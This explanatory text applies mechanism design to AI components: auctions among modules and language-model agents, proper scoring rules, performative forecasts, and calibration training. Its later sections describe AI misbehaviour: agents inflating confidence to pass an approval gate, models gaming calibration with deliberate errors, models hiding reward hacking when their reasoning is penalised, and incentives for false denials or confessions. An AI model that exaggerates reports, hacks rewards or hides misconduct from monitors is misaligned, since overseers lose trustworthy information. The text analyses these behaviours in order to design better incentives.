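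These results were hard to repeat. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt another version of the machine, and it typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks. They wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". Their version did better in a small maze with a reward of 100, where the surviving modules' bids all converged to 100.

Bids in these systems approached true values because programs lost auctions if they bid too little and lost money if they bid too much. But the winner paid its own bid, so a program gained by bidding below its value whenever it still won. According to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that modules updating their bids selfishly would arrive at the best plan for the whole system.

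### Honest bids and the best plan

Chang and colleagues supplied part of the missing theory in 2020. They defined a module's *Q-value* in a given state as the total reward the system can expect if that module acts now and the best module acts at every later step. If every module bids its Q-value, the highest bidder is by definition the module that should act, so the system follows the best possible plan. The remaining problem is to get modules to bid their Q-values.

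If control is worth exactly its Q-value to each module, a second-price auction at every state provably makes bidding that Q-value a dominant strategy, by the same argument as for the single auction in the first section. This result has little practical use by itself, though, because somebody has to know the Q-values to reward the winners. An engineer who knew them could skip the auction and pick the module with the highest one.

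In the version that a system can actually run, modules resell control as they do in the bucket brigade. The winner's profit is

r + γB − P

where r is the reward for its action, B is the highest bid in the next auction, and P is the second-highest bid in the current one. The discount factor γ, which is usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. Nobody needs to know the Q-values in advance, because a module can learn from experience what the states it produces sell for.

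### Why truth stops being dominant

A winning module resells the state it produces, so the value of winning depends on what later modules bid. Suppose module X would produce a state worth 0.8 and module Y would produce one worth 0.5. (Neither action brings an immediate reward, and we ignore discounting.) If later modules bid honestly, X can sell its state for 0.8, so it should bid 0.8. But if the later modules are half trained, they might bid only 0.2 for that state. If X then bids its Q-value of 0.8 and Y bids 0.5, X wins, pays 0.5, receives 0.2 and loses 0.3. X would have avoided this loss by bidding 0.2 and losing the auction.

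Bidding the Q-value is no longer a dominant strategy, because X's best bid depends on what later modules do. It is still X's best bid if all the other modules bid their Q-values, so all modules bidding their Q-values is a Nash equilibrium. Within a single auction, the second-price rule still gives X a reason to bid what its state will sell for, but that price now includes the effect of other modules' mistakes.

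Chang and colleagues get a stronger result when a task has a fixed last step. No module buys the final state, so each module's value at that step is its immediate reward, and bidding that reward is a dominant strategy. If modules at the step before can rely on those honest bids, bidding the Q-value is dominant for them too, and the same reasoning works back to the first step. Honest bidding is therefore the only equilibrium left when we repeatedly eliminate strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This is still weaker than dominance, because earlier modules have to rely on later ones to avoid such strategies.

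The argument also holds only if each module maximizes its profit from the current auction alone. Suppose a module expects to win two auctions in a row, and the second-highest bid in the second will be 0.8. If it bids 5 in the second auction, it still pays 0.8, but it also receives 5 because the winner of the first auction is the seller in the second. A module that maximized its total profit over the task would therefore overbid. Chang and colleagues avoid this by training each bid only on the profit from its own auction.

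### Overbidding and price bubbles

Even a single auction can settle into a bad equilibrium. In an example from Chang and colleagues, control is worth 1 to the first module and 2 to the second, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first module wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and gains 1. To win, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though control goes to the module that values it less. Honest bidding is still dominant, but the modules have no incentive to learn it, because switching to an honest bid would not increase either one's gain.

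When modules resell control, overbidding causes a second problem because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If a buyer bids 50 for a state worth 0.8 and the next bid is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 50. Modules at the previous step then compete to produce that state even if a different one would be better for the task. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. An imbalance in the transfers was often harmless in the previous section, but here it can change the system's plan because each payment determines what an earlier module will bid.

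To remedy both problems, they enter at least two copies of every module in each auction. They call the result a *cloned Vickrey society*, after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed the second-price auction. If both copies of the best module bid its Q-value, the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. Chang and colleagues prove that bidding the Q-value is a Nash equilibrium in such a society.

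But the theorem doesn't make this the only equilibrium. If we add a copy of each module to the example and the copies bid 0, the bids are 100, 0, 0 and 0, and still nobody can gain by changing. How the copies learn makes a difference. In the main experiments, both copies shared the same weights, so they drew their bids from the same distribution. If one copy learned to bid about 100, the other would too. The winner would then pay about 100 for something worth 1, and training would lower the bid. (Chang and colleagues also tried copies with separate weights and found little difference in overall performance.)

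### Tests on small tasks

In the experiments, each module's action was fixed and only its bidding was trained. A small neural network took the state as input and produced a distribution over bids between 0 and 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the network to increase the module's profit.

The simplest test had one step and four possible actions, worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers left out a random subset of modules in each round so that weaker ones sometimes won. They compared the cloned society with three systems that had only one module per action: a first-price auction, a second-price auction, and a system that gave winners the reward without charging them. Across three random seeds, the cloned society's bids were closest to the true values, and it chose the best actions. This is good evidence that modules can learn honest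 bids when they have close competitors, though only in a task where honest bids are easy to learn.

The second test, called Chain, had six positions in a line. One module moved the system left and another moved it right. The system earned 0.8 for reaching the right end within 20 steps. The researchers tried three payment rules, with and without copies, over five runs.

| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Bids without copies | Bids with copies |
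|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Near the true values, but with a bubble | Near the true values, but with a bubble |
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Near 0 | Positive, but less accurate than below |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Near 0 | Closest to the true values |

None of the societies without copies found the best plan. In the two that conserved credit, too little of the final reward passed back to earlier modules. In the Vickrey version, the module for moving left outbid the module for moving right. Adding copies didn't fix this bidding bubble, even though the theorem uses the Vickrey rule. Credit-conserving Vickrey with copies learned fastest, so Chang and colleagues used it in their larger tests.

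A third test shows that honest bids can still produce a bad plan. A system could earn 0.5 at every step by alternating between states A and B, or 0.3 at every step by staying in A. It used the credit-conserving rule without copies. Only one module had any use for B, so the second-highest bid there was 0 and the module that moved the system there earned nothing from resale. Ignoring discounting, that module honestly bid 0.5, its immediate reward. The module that would keep the system in A expected 0.3 plus a resale price of 0.5, so it honestly bid 0.8 and won every time. Adding copies raised the resale price of B, and the system learned a better plan.

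The two larger tests measured performance instead of honesty. In *Two Rooms*, an agent had to open a red door and then reach a green goal, using three skills it had learned beforehand. The researchers then moved the reward to a blue goal. The cloned society adapted much faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and a smaller share of its weights changed. Chang and colleagues propose that the society adapts faster because its modules learn separately, but they describe the evidence as suggestive.

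The last task used images of handwritten digits that had been rotated and shifted. Six modules could each rotate or shift the image, and the system earned a reward of 1 if a fixed classifier then recognised the digit. The society reached a mean return of 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014. It had learned to combine its modules well, but the researchers didn't compare this result with another method's or check the bids against true values.

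In all these tasks, every module observed the same state, could bid only between 0 and 1, and had no goal apart from its profit. The results therefore don't show how well the auction would work if a component had information the others lacked, or a goal that depended on what happened after it was paid.

### Markets of language models

Two projects from 2026 scale the idea up to language models, but neither relies on a reward for honest bidding. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives Baum's approach. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions for when to bid and what to do. The system sets an agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid when the agent enters, and the bid never changes. Agents pay their bids to the previous winner and also pay rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents and creates new ones from the instructions of successful agents.

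Agents with fixed bids can't respond to incentives, so selection has to make the bids accurate. Qi and colleagues prove that in any situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid ends up equal to the true value of acting or at most a small step below it. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, while those that bid too little can be replaced by slightly higher bidders. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that near-optimal agents keep arriving. The first assumption is strong, because payoffs include resale prices, which change as the population does. In their experiments, fixed bids worked better than bids the language models chose themselves.

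On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best run raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, but the average run reached only 43.9%. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without offspring of successful agents, and 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. Most of the gain therefore came from breeding and replacing agents, and the auction contributed relatively little.

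*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the cloned Vickrey society but rejects the clones. When a module bids against a copy of itself, the winner pays its full valuation and makes no profit. A company that owned the module would have no reason to take part, and even less reason to copy its own product. This objection is much weaker when a single developer runs the whole system and can copy modules freely.

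Another experiment used a simulated market in which translators bought a text in one language and sold it in another, and a finished translation earned $1. With only one translator for each pair of languages, some sellers had a single potential buyer. Under first-price rules, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing. The sellers couldn't cover their costs and dropped out, which left sellers earlier in the chain without competing buyers, and the market collapsed. Credit-conserving Vickrey failed in the same way. The ordinary Vickrey rule kept sellers in business, but the platform had to add as much as $0.88 to a single sale. With two translators per pair, whose costs differed slightly, two of the four bidding methods did well under first-price rules. With four translators, all of them did.

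Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price auction for their later tests because it needs no subsidy, but this meant giving up honest bids. Each agent estimates what control is worth, then bids a fraction of that estimate to keep a profit. (In the tests of the two Vickrey rules, the researchers fixed the bids at the agents' estimates, so those tests didn't examine whether agents would learn to be honest.) The estimate is a separate output, though, and training adjusts it only to predict the money the agent will actually receive, much as in Q-decomposition. An engineer who can read this output may therefore learn more from it than from the bid.

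The market of small Gemini models answered 73.4% of questions correctly in a simulated news-research task, for about 0.10 cents per question. A single agent using the same model got 48.4%, and one using a larger model got 78.8% but cost about 1.06 cents per question. The results depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. With PPO, the market's success rate was only 40.0%, because agents kept bidding too low as competition grew. The agents also based their bids on scores from a central language model, which rated how relevant each agent was at every step. Much of the knowledge about who should act therefore came from the central model and not from the agents' private information.

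### Bids that a formula sets

Other systems use auctions without letting the components choose their bids. *MoB* (Vyas, 2025) replaces the router, the part of a neural network that assigns data to experts, with a second-price auction. For each batch of data, the system computes every expert's bid from the expert's current error on the batch and an estimate of how much earlier knowledge it has to protect. The lowest bidder then trains on the batch. When four experts learned to recognise handwritten digits, two digits at a time, average accuracy was 88.8% with the auction, compared with 19.5% for a learned router and 46.2% for random assignment.

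Vyas proves that honest bidding is a dominant strategy and credits it with part of this success. But the program calculates every bid, so these experts can't bid dishonestly, and the payment doesn't appear in the loss that trains the winner. The improvement shows that the formula assigns data well, which it would do equally well without payments. *Agora* (2026) also calculates bids for its language-model agents, using their calibrated confidence and costs. If training rewarded these agents for winning tasks, they could still gain by overstating their confidence.

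Incentive compatibility has a clearer purpose when separate parties own the agents. *IEMAS* (2026) proposes an auction for this setting, in which clients bid to have work done and agents submit asking prices. Each agent's quality, delay and cost are uncertain in advance, so the auction uses predictions of them, and its guarantees also depend on those predictions.

### More than one module at a time

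Almost all these markets sell the entire state of a task to one module at each step. This makes ownership clear, but it prevents modules from working in parallel, and each bidder has to value the entire state even if its job concerns only a small part. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes dividing the state into separate goods that different modules can buy and transform at the same time. For example, one module could buy a program's test results while another buys its documentation.

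A second-price auction for a single item no longer covers this case, because a module may want two goods only if it can get both. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure can find prices at which every good has a buyer, although finding such prices is often computationally intractable. They also leave the design of the trading rules for later work. A module that buys a large share of some good could lower the good's price by understating its own demand, and their proposal doesn't yet prevent this.

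## Honest reports about facts that can be checked

In the markets in the previous section, a module reports what control is worth to it, which nobody else can observe. Many components instead report on something outside themselves. For example, a monitor might report how likely a program is to crash, and the system can then run the program to see whether it does. When the system can check a report later, it can reward the report for matching the outcome, without an auction or payments between components.

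### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a score based on its stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a monitor assigns probability p to a program crashing and reports r. An obvious rule sets the penalty to the distance between r and the outcome, counting a crash as 1 and no crash as 0. But if p is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.6 − 0.2r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the monitor does best by reporting that a crash is certain.

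The *Brier score* charges the square of the distance. The monitor's expected score is then

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report r affects only the term −(r − p)², which is highest when r equals the monitor's belief p, so an honest report gets the best score on average. If the monitor's belief is 0.6, an honest report scores −0.24 on average, a report of 0.7 scores −0.25, and a report of 1 scores −0.40.

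A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report always gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. The logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) reviews a theorem that covers all such rules. Each strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex function G, where G(p) is the expected score for honestly reporting p. Reporting r instead gives

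G(r) + G′(r)(p − r),

which is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at r. Such a line lies below a convex curve except where it touches, so a lie always scores less. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p).

Convexity also rewards a forecaster for learning more. A monitor that assigns a claim a probability of 0.5 expects a Brier score of −0.25. A test that settles the question would raise its expected score to 0, so the test is worth running if it uses resources worth less than 0.25 points. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler that describes scoring rules as a way to encourage both careful assessment and honesty.

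A component's score depends only on its own report and the fact, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other components report. If twenty monitors forecast the same crash and nineteen of them lie, the twentieth still does best by reporting what it believes. Another monitor's warning might change that belief, but the best report is then the new belief.

### What the result assumes

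This argument requires that the system later observes the fact, that the report doesn't influence the fact, and that the reporter cares only about its expected score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes the assumption about influence from a 1956 paper by McCarthy: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The next section covers facts that nobody ever observes.

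*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that scoring rules implicitly assume that the forecaster maximises expected utility, and *Prior knowledge elicitation* adds that the forecaster must be risk-neutral, which people often aren't. Reinforcement learning fits these assumptions better, since it normally trains a component to raise its average reward, but the training code can still remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the code caps the penalty for any single report at 0.25. A monitor with a belief of 0.8 then loses 0.082 on average by reporting honestly and only 0.05 by reporting 1, because the cap makes the penalty for being wrong the same in both cases.

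Engineers also spoil the incentive for honesty if they keep only the best forecaster. Suppose two monitors both believe the next program has a 60% chance of crashing, and the system keeps whichever scores better on that program. If both report 0.6, each has an even chance of being kept. If one reports 0.61 instead, it is kept whenever the program crashes, which it believes is 60% likely. Each monitor's best report depends on what the other reports, so honesty is no longer dominant. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Witkowski and co-authors which found that winner-take-all prizes push forecasters towards extreme forecasts. Comparing the monitors over many programs should weaken the effect, because luck then matters less.

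### Forecasts that change the outcome

A component might forecast the probability that a job will finish on time, while a scheduler gives more compute to jobs with higher forecasts. Suppose a forecast of r makes the job finish on time with probability 0.2 + 0.6r. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, and its average Brier score is −0.25. If the component forecasts 1, the job finishes on time with probability 0.8, and the average score rises to −0.20. A forecast of 0 reduces the job's compute, lowers the probability to 0.2, and also scores −0.20. Both false forecasts score better than the accurate one because they make the outcome more predictable.

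Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it matches the forecaster's belief after it is published, and show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

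Even with two outcomes, such a rule can be awkward to use. In the example, the rule with G(p) = e³⁰ᵖ makes 0.55 the best forecast, and the job then finishes with probability 0.53. But an honest forecast of 1 scores about ten trillion times as high as an honest forecast of 0, so differences among low forecasts might barely affect training. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a model with audits and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

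The training method may matter as much as the scoring rule. Suppose the component forecasts 0.8 and 68% of jobs finish. If engineers retrain it to match the results in its logs, it will forecast 0.68, and 61% will finish. Further rounds of retraining bring the forecast to the fixed point at 0.5. Reinforcement learning on the score would instead push it from 0.8 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that *performative stability*, which requires only that a forecast be the best one for the outcomes it led to, favours fixed points. The subagents in Q-decomposition stayed honest for a similar reason, since they were trained to predict rewards and not to influence the arbitrator.

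### Forecasts that choose between plans

The designer could instead ask for a separate probability for each thing the system might do, but only the action the system takes will have a result to check. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. A component forecasts both, and the system runs the plan with the higher forecast and applies the Brier score to that forecast. If the component is honest, the system runs A, and the component scores −0.24 on average. If it forecasts 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the system runs B, and the component averages −0.09. The dishonest forecast scores better because B's likely failure is easier to predict than A's result.

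Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied systems that always take the action with the highest forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives good incentives in this case, then worked out which differentiable rules do. In the example, adding a bonus of 1 whenever the chosen plan succeeds fixes the Brier score's incentives. An honest forecast of p then earns −p(1 − p) + p = p² on average, which is 0.36 if the system runs A and 0.01 if it runs B.

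The component still has no reason to be accurate about the plan that the system rejects. Forecasting 0.3 for B would serve it as well as 0.1, since nobody will find out how B would have turned out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when reports drive the decision, a designer can get an honest report only of the expected utility of the recommended action. An engineer therefore can't learn how bad the alternatives were this way.

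Several forecasters are harder to manage than one. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* describes a *market scoring rule*, in which forecasters revise a shared forecast one after another. Each receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so it gains by making the shared forecast more accurate. This works for ordinary prediction, but Othman and Sandholm proved that when the forecasts also determine which action is taken, a forecaster can always gain by exaggerating.

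For example, suppose the shared forecasts are 0.8 for plan A and 0.2 for plan B. The next component has information showing that A's forecast is right but B's should be 0.6. If it reports 0.8 and 0.6, the system still runs A, and the component earns nothing because it didn't change A's forecast. If it instead reports 0.81 for B, the system runs B, which works 60% of the time, while A works 80% of the time. The component then earns (0.2 − 0.6)² − (0.81 − 0.6)² = 0.116 on average. A bonus for success doesn't help, because it cancels when the system subtracts one score from the other.

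According to Lovén and colleagues, Chen and co-authors (2014) showed how to fix this. The system commits to choosing its action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action it scores. For example, it might run the favourite plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and multiply the score by ten when it runs the other plan. Each forecast then earns its full score on average, whichever plan is the favourite. The component in the example would earn 0.16 from B's forecast if it is honest and 0.116 if it exaggerates.

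Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a market of learning agents with strictly proper decision scores, on a kind of task where the system makes many similar choices and a few bad ones do little harm. These scores are much less attractive when one option might delete a database, because they require the system to sometimes carry out a plan it expects to fail. The occasional large scores would also make training noisier.

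### Forecasts that win permission to act

A component may also gain more from its report than the score. Suppose a coding component believes its edit has a 0.6 probability of working. The system lets it make the edit only if it reports at least 0.7, and making the edit is worth 0.05 to the component. The system also scores blocked edits, perhaps by testing them on a copy of the program.

If the component reports honestly, its expected score is −0.24 and the system blocks the edit. If it reports 0.7, its expected score falls by 0.01 to −0.25, but it gains 0.05 from acting, for a total of −0.20. The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations very lightly, so the same lie raises the component's expected total for any belief above about 0.48, the point at which reporting 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.05.

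Making the score a hundred times larger narrows this range but doesn't close it. A component with a belief between about 0.68 and 0.7 would still report 0.7. The designer could instead charge 0.05 for permission, which would exactly cancel the benefit. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* found that an honest mechanism would need this charge.

A designer who can't charge for permission can raise the threshold to allow for the exaggeration. Here the right threshold is about 0.92.

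| Belief | Report with a threshold of 0.70 | Decision | Report with a threshold of 0.92 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Block | 0.40 | Block |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | Allow | 0.60 | Block |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Allow | 0.92 | Allow |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Allow | 0.95 | Allow |

With the higher threshold, the system allows exactly the edits it should, but a report of 0.92 can now come from a component with any belief from 0.70 to 0.92. Lovén and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind produces the best possible decisions for a designer who can set only the approval rule. The proof requires the benefit to be the same for every task and no larger than (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09. If the benefit were 0.10, some components with beliefs below 0.70 would report 1 and get permission, and no threshold could exclude them.

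A gradual approval rule still gives a component reason to exaggerate. If the probability of approval equals the report, a component that gets 0.05 from acting adds 0.025 to each report, up to a maximum of 1. This is a smaller lie, but the rule also approves 40% of the edits for which a component reports 0.4.

Small exaggerations are also hard to detect. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 comparable cases are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1, and about 9,600 are enough for 0.025, with at most a 5% chance of missing the exaggeration and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of cases must grow with the inverse square of the exaggeration, unless the reports are close to 0 or 1.

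### The credibility trilemma

Lovén and colleagues derive a more general impossibility result from this setting. An agent chooses an action and reports how likely it is to succeed, and a gate approves or refuses the action based on the report. They name three properties that a designer might want:

- *Helpfulness*: the agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- *Calibration*: the agent always reports the action's true probability of success.
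- *Autonomy*: the gate always approves.

The theorem applies when the agent knows the probability of success, the designer doesn't, and a strictly proper rule scores the reports. On some tasks, even the best action must also have a probability of success below the approval threshold. Under these conditions, no agent can have all three properties.

The proof is short. On one of these tasks, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses the best action and reports its true probability, which is below the threshold, so the gate doesn't reliably approve. This would be true even of an agent with no interest in autonomy, and the gate exists to refuse such actions. The theorem therefore rules out less than the word "trilemma" suggests. It shows that no training method can produce an agent that always does the best thing, tells the truth and never has to ask, unless the agent is reliable enough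 to clear the threshold on every task.

With a sharp threshold, an agent can have any two of the properties if every task has some safe action that clears the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 0.7 probability of success, and a coding agent can either restructure a program, which would be most useful and works with probability 0.6, or make a smaller repair, which works with probability 0.9. The agent can propose the restructuring and report 0.6 honestly, in which case the gate will block it. It can propose the restructuring and falsely claim 0.7. Or it can make the smaller repair without lying or asking for help.

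The theorem depends on a strict definition of calibration. Many audits use a weaker test that groups reports by stated confidence and checks how often each group is right. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.6 on half its tasks and 0.9 on the other half, and it reports 0.75 every time. It succeeds 75% of the time, so it passes the audit. It also clears a threshold of 0.7 on every task, and the gate can't use its reports to identify the risky ones.

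The results on incentives are more useful to an engineer than the trilemma itself. Lovén and colleagues prove that any approval rule that responds to the report makes a strictly proper score improper. They also show that, under certain conditions, gradient-based training pushes reports above the truth however small the reward for autonomy is, so a component can inflate its reports without planning to deceive. They tested their predictions in 540 configurations of Best-of-N, a method that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results supported all five hypotheses and replicated on two more families of open-weight models. This is good evidence that selecting on such a reward favours inflated reports, though selecting among finished responses differs from training a model.

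Two proposed solutions both remove the agent's autonomy on the risky tasks. In the first, the agent commits to passing these tasks to a competent person or model, and an enforcement mechanism blocks any departure from this policy. The agent's honesty then comes from enforcement rather than from its rewards. In the second, a separate critic reports the probability of success and is rewarded only by the Brier score, so it gains nothing from approval.

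The critic needs the information that the acting component has. If it gets this information from the acting component's own report, the incentive to lie shifts to that report. The critic can also make bad decisions despite a good score. If its estimates are 0.05 too high, its Brier score worsens by only 0.0025 on average, but with an approval threshold of 0.70 it wrongly approves every action with a true probability between 0.65 and 0.70.

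### Training models to state their confidence

Language models can learn from proper scoring rules when the reward pays for nothing but correct answers and accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this on questions with known answers. The usual reward in such training is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence as well, and rewarded it with

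1 if correct − (confidence − 1 if correct, or 0 if wrong)².

A Brier score alone can reward deliberate errors, because the model also chooses the answer. If its best answer is right with probability 0.6, an honest report has an expected score of −0.24, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only for calibration may learn to do this. Adding 1 for a correct answer raises the expected reward for the best answer to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error at 0. The same bonus fixed the choice between plans A and B for the same reason.

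The bonus doesn't work with every proper rule. With the natural logarithm as the score, the best answer's average reward is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the deliberate error again gets a higher reward. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for any bounded proper rule if the bonus for correctness is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, for answers grouped by confidence.

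| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule made the model's confidence much more accurate and barely affected its answers. On HotpotQA, the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, which is no better than chance, for the model trained only for correctness. A model that always stated its average accuracy, like the agent that reported 0.75 on every task, could also get a low calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

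Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the model rewarded only for correctness the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained with the scoring rule, its error was still 0.09.

They also trained a second model, something close to a separate critic, to judge whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, slightly worse than the single model's. After training on mathematics problems, the second model was better than the single model at telling right answers from wrong ones on similar problems, but not on other datasets. Separating the roles therefore reduced accuracy only a little in these tests, though it required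 running two large models.

A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. It was thus most reliably honest on the kind of question where training had rewarded honesty.

The experiment also met the conditions of the theory unusually well. The model's stated confidence didn't affect whether it was allowed to act, and nothing else rewarded high confidence. Damani and colleagues later used the stated confidences to weight votes among several answers, which gave more accurate results than a plain majority vote. But training didn't reward the model for winning these votes. If it had, the model would have had a reason to overstate its confidence.

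An automatic checker decided which answers were correct, and on HotpotQA it required an exact match with the reference answer. The model therefore scores best, on average, by reporting the probability that the checker will accept its answer. If the model estimates a 90% chance that its answer is right, but the checker rejects a third of right answers because of their wording, the best confidence to report is 60%. An engineer who reads that number as the probability of being right will underestimate how often the model is right.

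### A penalty on written reasoning

When a component reports what it has done, engineers usually want to discourage some of the conduct it reports. If they penalise the report as well, the component may stop reporting. One example of such conduct is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task as intended. Google analysed an existing training run in which a model's written reasoning could affect its reward, to estimate how training on that reasoning affects what the model admits about such shortcuts.

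According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

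If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. An engineer who judged progress by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

In mechanism design terms, the penalty discouraged honest reports. A model that took a shortcut and wrote about it could lose reward, while one that took the same shortcut silently was more likely to keep it. Google found that the hacking language stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the silence. However, this was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

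### Rewarding a confession

The opposite approach is to reward an honest report of bad conduct and keep that reward separate from the reward for the conduct. OpenAI described such a method, called *confessions*, in December 2025. The model reports on its own conduct, and the reward for the report depends only on how honest the report is.

When the honesty reward is separate from the task reward, even a weak judge can be enough to make confessing the better choice. Suppose a model has taken a shortcut, and it earns 1 if the judge accepts its report as honest and 0 otherwise. The judge accepts every true confession but catches only 10% of false denials. Confessing earns 1 and denying earns 0.9 on average, so the model should confess. If engineers also deducted 0.3 from its task reward for admitting the shortcut, confessing would earn a net 0.7, and the model would do better to deny it unless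 the judge caught more than 30% of false denials.

This calculation assumes that the judge accepts every true report. If it rejects 20% of true confessions because it can't find any sign of the shortcut, confessing earns 0.8 on average while denying still earns 0.9, so the reward for honesty trains the model to lie. The judge would be most likely to make this mistake when the misconduct is subtle, which is also when engineers most need a confession to discover it.

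If the judge accepts every confession but wrongly rejects 5% of true denials, an innocent model earns more by falsely confessing. The judge therefore has to check confessions as carefully as denials. It can do this fairly well if the question is whether the model opened a file, because the system keeps a record. It's much harder if the question is why the model chose one plan over another, because the judge may have little evidence besides the model's own account.

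## Honest reports about facts that cannot be checked

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but often no outcome is available. A monitor may report why another component chose a plan, or how dangerous a line of research would be, and it may never become clear whether the report was right. An engineer might hope to avoid scoring by giving every component the same goal, so that none gains by misleading the others.

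### Shared aims

Shared aims can make honesty an equilibrium, but they don't make it a dominant strategy. Suppose two detectors see independent signals, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system acts only if both detectors report 1. Acting is worth 1 to each detector if both signals are 1, and −3 otherwise. Not acting is worth 0.

If the other detector is honest, a detector that saw 1 gets 0.5 on average by reporting 1 and nothing by reporting 0. A detector that saw 0 gets nothing by reporting 0 and −1.5 on average by reporting 1. Honesty is never worse than lying, whichever signal the other detector saw, so honest reporting by both is an ex post equilibrium.

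Now suppose a fault makes the other detector report 1 every time. If the working detector sees 1 and reports it, the system acts, but half the time the other signal was 0. Reporting 1 is then worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, and reporting 0 is worth 0. Lying is therefore better for both the detector and the whole system. Components that train together could easily learn such lies, since many of them report badly early on. If an engineer later repaired the faulty detector, its partner would still report 0, and the system would not act until the partner was retrained.

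A Groves mechanism with every hᵢ set to zero also gives all components a common objective, and it makes honesty a dominant strategy. But each component in a Groves mechanism has all the information that determines its own value for an outcome. A detector here has only half of the information that determines the value of acting, and the system gets the other half from a report that may be false.

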